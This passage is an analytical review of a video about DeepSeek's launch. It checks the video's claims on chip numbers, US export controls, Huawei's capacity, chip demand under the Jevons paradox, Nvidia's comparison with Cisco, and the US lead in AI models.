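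The presenter then says that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had collected up to 50,000 Nvidia chips before the United States banned their export. On 31 January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more of the weaker H20. The H800 and H20 came out only after the first ban, so Liang cannot have bought those before it. High-Flyer did buy 10,000 older A100s in 2021, and DeepSeek later used A100s for preliminary experiments on R1.

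An estimate of 50,000 chips doesn't contradict DeepSeek's account. The company said that it trained V3 on 2,048 chips, but it didn't say these were its only chips. AI companies also need many chips for experiments and for serving users. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's computing out of the original paper to hide how many chips it had. The revised version reports that DeepSeek used 512 H800s, for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and 80 hours to train R1. These figures come from DeepSeek itself, but they are consistent with the rest of its account.

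There is no good evidence for the rumour of 200,000 advanced chips, which the presenter attributes to unnamed reports. That many H800s could have supplied all the chip-hours used for V3 in about 14 hours, but DeepSeek says the main training took almost two months.

The presenter also mentions a theory that High-Flyer bet against Nvidia's shares and leaked false information to make them fall. He calls it a conspiracy theory, and no evidence for it has emerged. The cost figure had also been public for a month before the crash, and it has held up well.

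In 2026, Liang reportedly told investors in a leaked talk that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer ones. Cunningham judges this enough to answer users' requests and do much of the later training. But DeepSeek still appears to keep Nvidia chips for its most important training runs, so the presenter was too quick to suggest that cheaper Chinese chips could now replace them.

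## The DeepSeek video on export controls, Nvidia and the American lead

The presenter also says that the American chip ban may have backfired, that cheaper AI will increase demand for chips, and that the most advanced AI will stay American for now. By December 2026, the first claim looked half right, and events had so far supported the other two.

### Did the export controls backfire?

The presenter suggests that the US ban on exporting Nvidia's best chips backfired. The United States imposed it because it thought China could not build competitive AI without those chips. Chinese engineers then had to make up for the missing computing power with ingenuity, and they succeeded.

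This is partly right, because DeepSeek's engineers would have had less reason to work around slow links if they could have bought unrestricted chips. But mixture of experts and 8-bit training saved more than those workarounds did, and Western developers who could buy any chip they wanted were using both.

DeepSeek's engineers may also have learned to save computing power before the ban. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, links their skill with hardware to the team's origins in computerised trading, where they got used to making the most of their machines. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports his remarks in *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026). Lee also said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers technical questions, and that they had suggested improvements to Nvidia's chip designs.

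The presenter could have made a stronger case that the ban backfired by arguing that it gave Chinese chipmakers customers. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek said the Ascend 950 was already handling substantial traffic from real users, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens. The model typically began its answer after 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens a second. These are good speeds for such long requests, though the system had already processed and stored most of the input. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a reported plan by DeepSeek to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips at a data centre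 there.

DeepSeek's December statement is about running a finished model, which is easier to move to new chips than training one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, considers the software for Chinese chips unstable and poorly documented. Its *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* therefore predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips for at least a few years whenever they can get them.

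### China's shortage of chips

The main reply to the presenter is that China still has far too few chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's Ascend 950 also calculates only about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. With a quarter as many chips, each a seventh as fast, Huawei would produce about a twenty-eighth of Nvidia's computing power, which Somala and Bye round to "roughly 25×" less.

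Export controls are a large part of the reason. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced chip-printing machines, so it cannot fit as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does for Nvidia. Huawei can compensate with bigger chips, but these cost more and have more defects. It can also connect thousands of chips into one system, but chips that are farther apart exchange data more slowly. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

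In September 2026 Huawei put off selling AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand even at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of the gap. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on its buildings in satellite images. They used the amount of heat these units can remove to work out how much electricity the computers could draw, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside and how many.

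Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top figure is about an eighth of Colossus 2, and the central projection in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) doesn't reach that figure until early 2028. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. DeepSeek's planned data centre would be about the same size, since its 160,000 Ascend 950s, each about half as fast as an H100, would equal some 80,000 H100s.

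More efficient methods don't make up for this shortage, because American companies can use them too. The presenter himself argues later in the video that nothing prevents these companies from copying DeepSeek's published improvements. If both sides train equally efficiently, the side with more chips can still train larger models and run more experiments.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries, which left a large gap in the controls. The Commerce Department moved to close it with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Its export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing restrictions.

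According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Significant means a combined score above 12 million, on the same scale that gives one A100 a score of 4,992. An H800 scores about 16,000, so about 750 of them would reach the limit. The 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3 would have scored nearly three times the limit.

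Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying American companies in those countries are exempt.

Washington would have little reason for such a rule if Chinese developers no longer wanted American chips. But the gap also makes it hard to know how well the ban works, since the ban has never been in force without large gaps. Chips may also be reaching China through smuggling. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that congressional committees are investigating the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China.

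Supporters of the ban worry more about relaxing it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Whether the ban backfired on the United States therefore depends on its purpose. The presenter says it was meant to stop China from building competitive models, and it failed to do that. But it has so far kept China short of computing power. The presenter could still be right in the long run if DeepSeek and other Chinese customers help Huawei become a serious rival to Nvidia, but that would take many years according to Epoch AI's forecast.

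### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

Second, the presenter argues that cheaper AI need not hurt Nvidia. He bases this on the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because engines that burned less coal were cheaper to run and people would find more uses for them.

The paradox depends on how strongly people respond to a lower price, because total spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Suppose a company uses an AI model 100 times a day at $1 a time, and the price falls to 10 cents. If it now uses the model 2,000 times a day, its daily spending doubles from $100 to $200. At 1,000 uses, spending stays at $100, and at 500 it falls to $50.

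Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which must be above 1 for the paradox to occur. If the elasticity is constant, it equals the logarithm of the growth in use divided by the logarithm of the fall in price. The twentyfold increase gives log 20 / log 10, or 1.3, and the fivefold increase gives 0.7.

The presenter cites cars and household appliances, which have become more efficient while total demand for oil and electricity has grown. These examples don't prove his point, since oil demand grew partly because more people could afford cars, and it might have grown even faster if engines had stayed inefficient. AI is a better candidate for the paradox because many possible uses are still too expensive, whereas most drivers wouldn't drive ten times as far if petrol cost a tenth as much.

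Nvidia's sales since the video fit his prediction. In May, June and July 2026 the company's revenue and profit more than doubled, according to The Brussels Times' *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (2026). Nvidia forecast revenue growth of 70 per cent for its next financial year, compared with the 45 per cent analysts had expected. The collapse in demand that investors feared in January 2025 has not happened. These figures don't show that lower costs caused the growth, though, since AI companies were also buying chips to build larger models.

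### Nvidia's shares and the comparison with Cisco

The share price is a much less reliable guide. Nvidia fell by 16.9 per cent on 27 January 2025 (Choe, 2025, *Tech stocks tank as Chinese AI competitor makes its debut*), so the presenter's "almost 20%" is a little high. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, according to Fox Business' *China's DeepSeek derails Nasdaq, Nvidia, AI darlings*, which implies a fall from about $3.5 trillion to $2.9 trillion. By 27 August 2026 Nvidia was worth more than $5.4 trillion.

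In November the shares fell again for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek, so the share price that month was a poor guide to chip demand. Huang had resigned after admitting to an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy. When the board reinstated him eleven days later, on 23 November, the shares rose 31.5 per cent in a day, according to Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026). Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, put the gain at about a quarter of Nvidia's value that day. Nvidia was therefore worth about $3 trillion before the rise, close to its value after the DeepSeek crash, and about $4 trillion afterwards.

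In the first half of the video, the presenter compares Nvidia with Cisco, which made equipment for internet connections and was one of the most valuable companies in the world in 2000. Investors expected Cisco's sales to keep soaring, but demand disappointed, competitors appeared and unsold inventory piled up. He says the shares collapsed on 27 March 2000 and never recovered. That date was their peak, and most of the fall came over the following two and a half years. He was right that they had not recovered by January 2025, but they closed above the old peak in December 2025.

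So far Nvidia's business has not followed Cisco's. About nineteen months after its peak, Cisco reported quarterly sales about a third lower than a year earlier. Nvidia's sales were still doubling nineteen months after the DeepSeek crash. Cisco lent customers money to buy its equipment, and Nvidia similarly invests in companies that buy its chips. If those companies cannot earn enough from AI, Nvidia could lose both sales and the value of its investments. James St. Aubin, an investment manager quoted by Xinhua, said Huang's return did nothing to settle investors' doubts about whether AI spending will pay off.

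The Cisco example and the Jevons paradox are compatible, although the presenter treats them as supporting opposite conclusions. People used the internet far more after 2000, as the paradox would suggest, but Cisco's shareholders still lost most of their money because they had paid too much for their shares. The presenter comes close to this view at the end of the video, when he calls the fall in technology shares a reasonable correction that need not mean the companies will lose business.

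### Who has the best models?

Third, the presenter judges that the best AI will still come from the United States, "at least for now". He points out that most people were comparing R1 with OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI was about to release a much better model, o3. He was right about o3, although OpenAI released only a small version that week and the full model in April. As of December 2026, the strongest public models still come from American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), and the best Chinese ones are some months behind.

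A lead of months is also about what the United States had at the time of the video. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched o1 on many tests four months later. This supports both the presenter's judgment and the worry behind his title, that a Chinese company could follow closely.

Some of his reasons are weaker than his conclusion. He says that language models aren't the main goal of the big technology companies, which hope to earn more from robots and self-driving cars, and that a better Chinese model would hurt them about as much as better Chinese headphones would hurt Apple. But language models have become the core product of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google has built models that control robots on top of its language model, Gemini. The headphone comparison understates how much a company could lose by falling behind.

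The presenter also says that DeepSeek cannot copy Meta or Google because their models are closed. This is wrong about Meta, which had let developers download its Llama models since 2023.

His best reason is that American companies knowingly overspend to stay in front. He gives it after quoting Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, who asked whether more than 95 per cent of the cost of developing AI was unnecessary. The chips the companies bought with that money are a large part of the advantage they still have.

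### How the video tells the story

The video presents the release of an AI model as a fight between two countries. The presenter calls the People's Republic of China the "culprit" for the crash and ends by asking viewers whether China will destroy the United States in the AI market. DeepSeek is a private company owned by a hedge fund, but he often treats it and China as the same thing.

According to *DeepSeek, another Sputnik* (Fernández-Galiano, 2025), the American investor Marc Andreessen described R1 in similar terms, calling it a "Sputnik moment" after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957, and many newspapers repeated the phrase. The article dates the launch of R1 to 27 January, the day of the crash, but DeepSeek had released it a week earlier. The comparison is misleading in one important way, because DeepSeek released R1 openly for others to use, while the Soviet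 Union did not publish its rocket designs.

Other accounts start the story earlier than the video does. 凤凰网 begins in May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist, and presents DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips as an answer to the problem Chinese companies faced then. *DeepSeek, IA y chips* (Borràs, 2025), a paper for the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, goes back to China's blocking of American social networks in the late 2000s. Both accounts make the rivalry look like a long series of moves by two governments rather than the sudden stock market shock it seems to be in the video.

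The focus on share prices suits the channel's business. Early in the video, the presenter invites viewers to join a club and receive free investment lessons, and he reminds them at the end. He is also sympathetic to competition. He praises DeepSeek for breaking up an oligopoly and giving its app away, and he hopes cheap AI will let small companies build models for their own needs.

The presenter worries only about money and which country will win. He doesn't discuss regulation or any danger from AI itself, such as misuse or loss of control. He also never mentions Europe, which is odd for a video aimed partly at Spain. García García treats DeepSeek largely as a problem of governance and argues that it leaves Europe in a fragile position. The European Union had hoped to lead by regulating AI, but the United States was moving away from common rules and the large platforms did not want to apply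 European law elsewhere. He also thinks Europe needs much more investment.

The presenter promises that the next video will look more closely at the technological war between China and the United States and at what may happen next. It is unclear whether that video came out, but if it did, he may have covered some of these subjects there.
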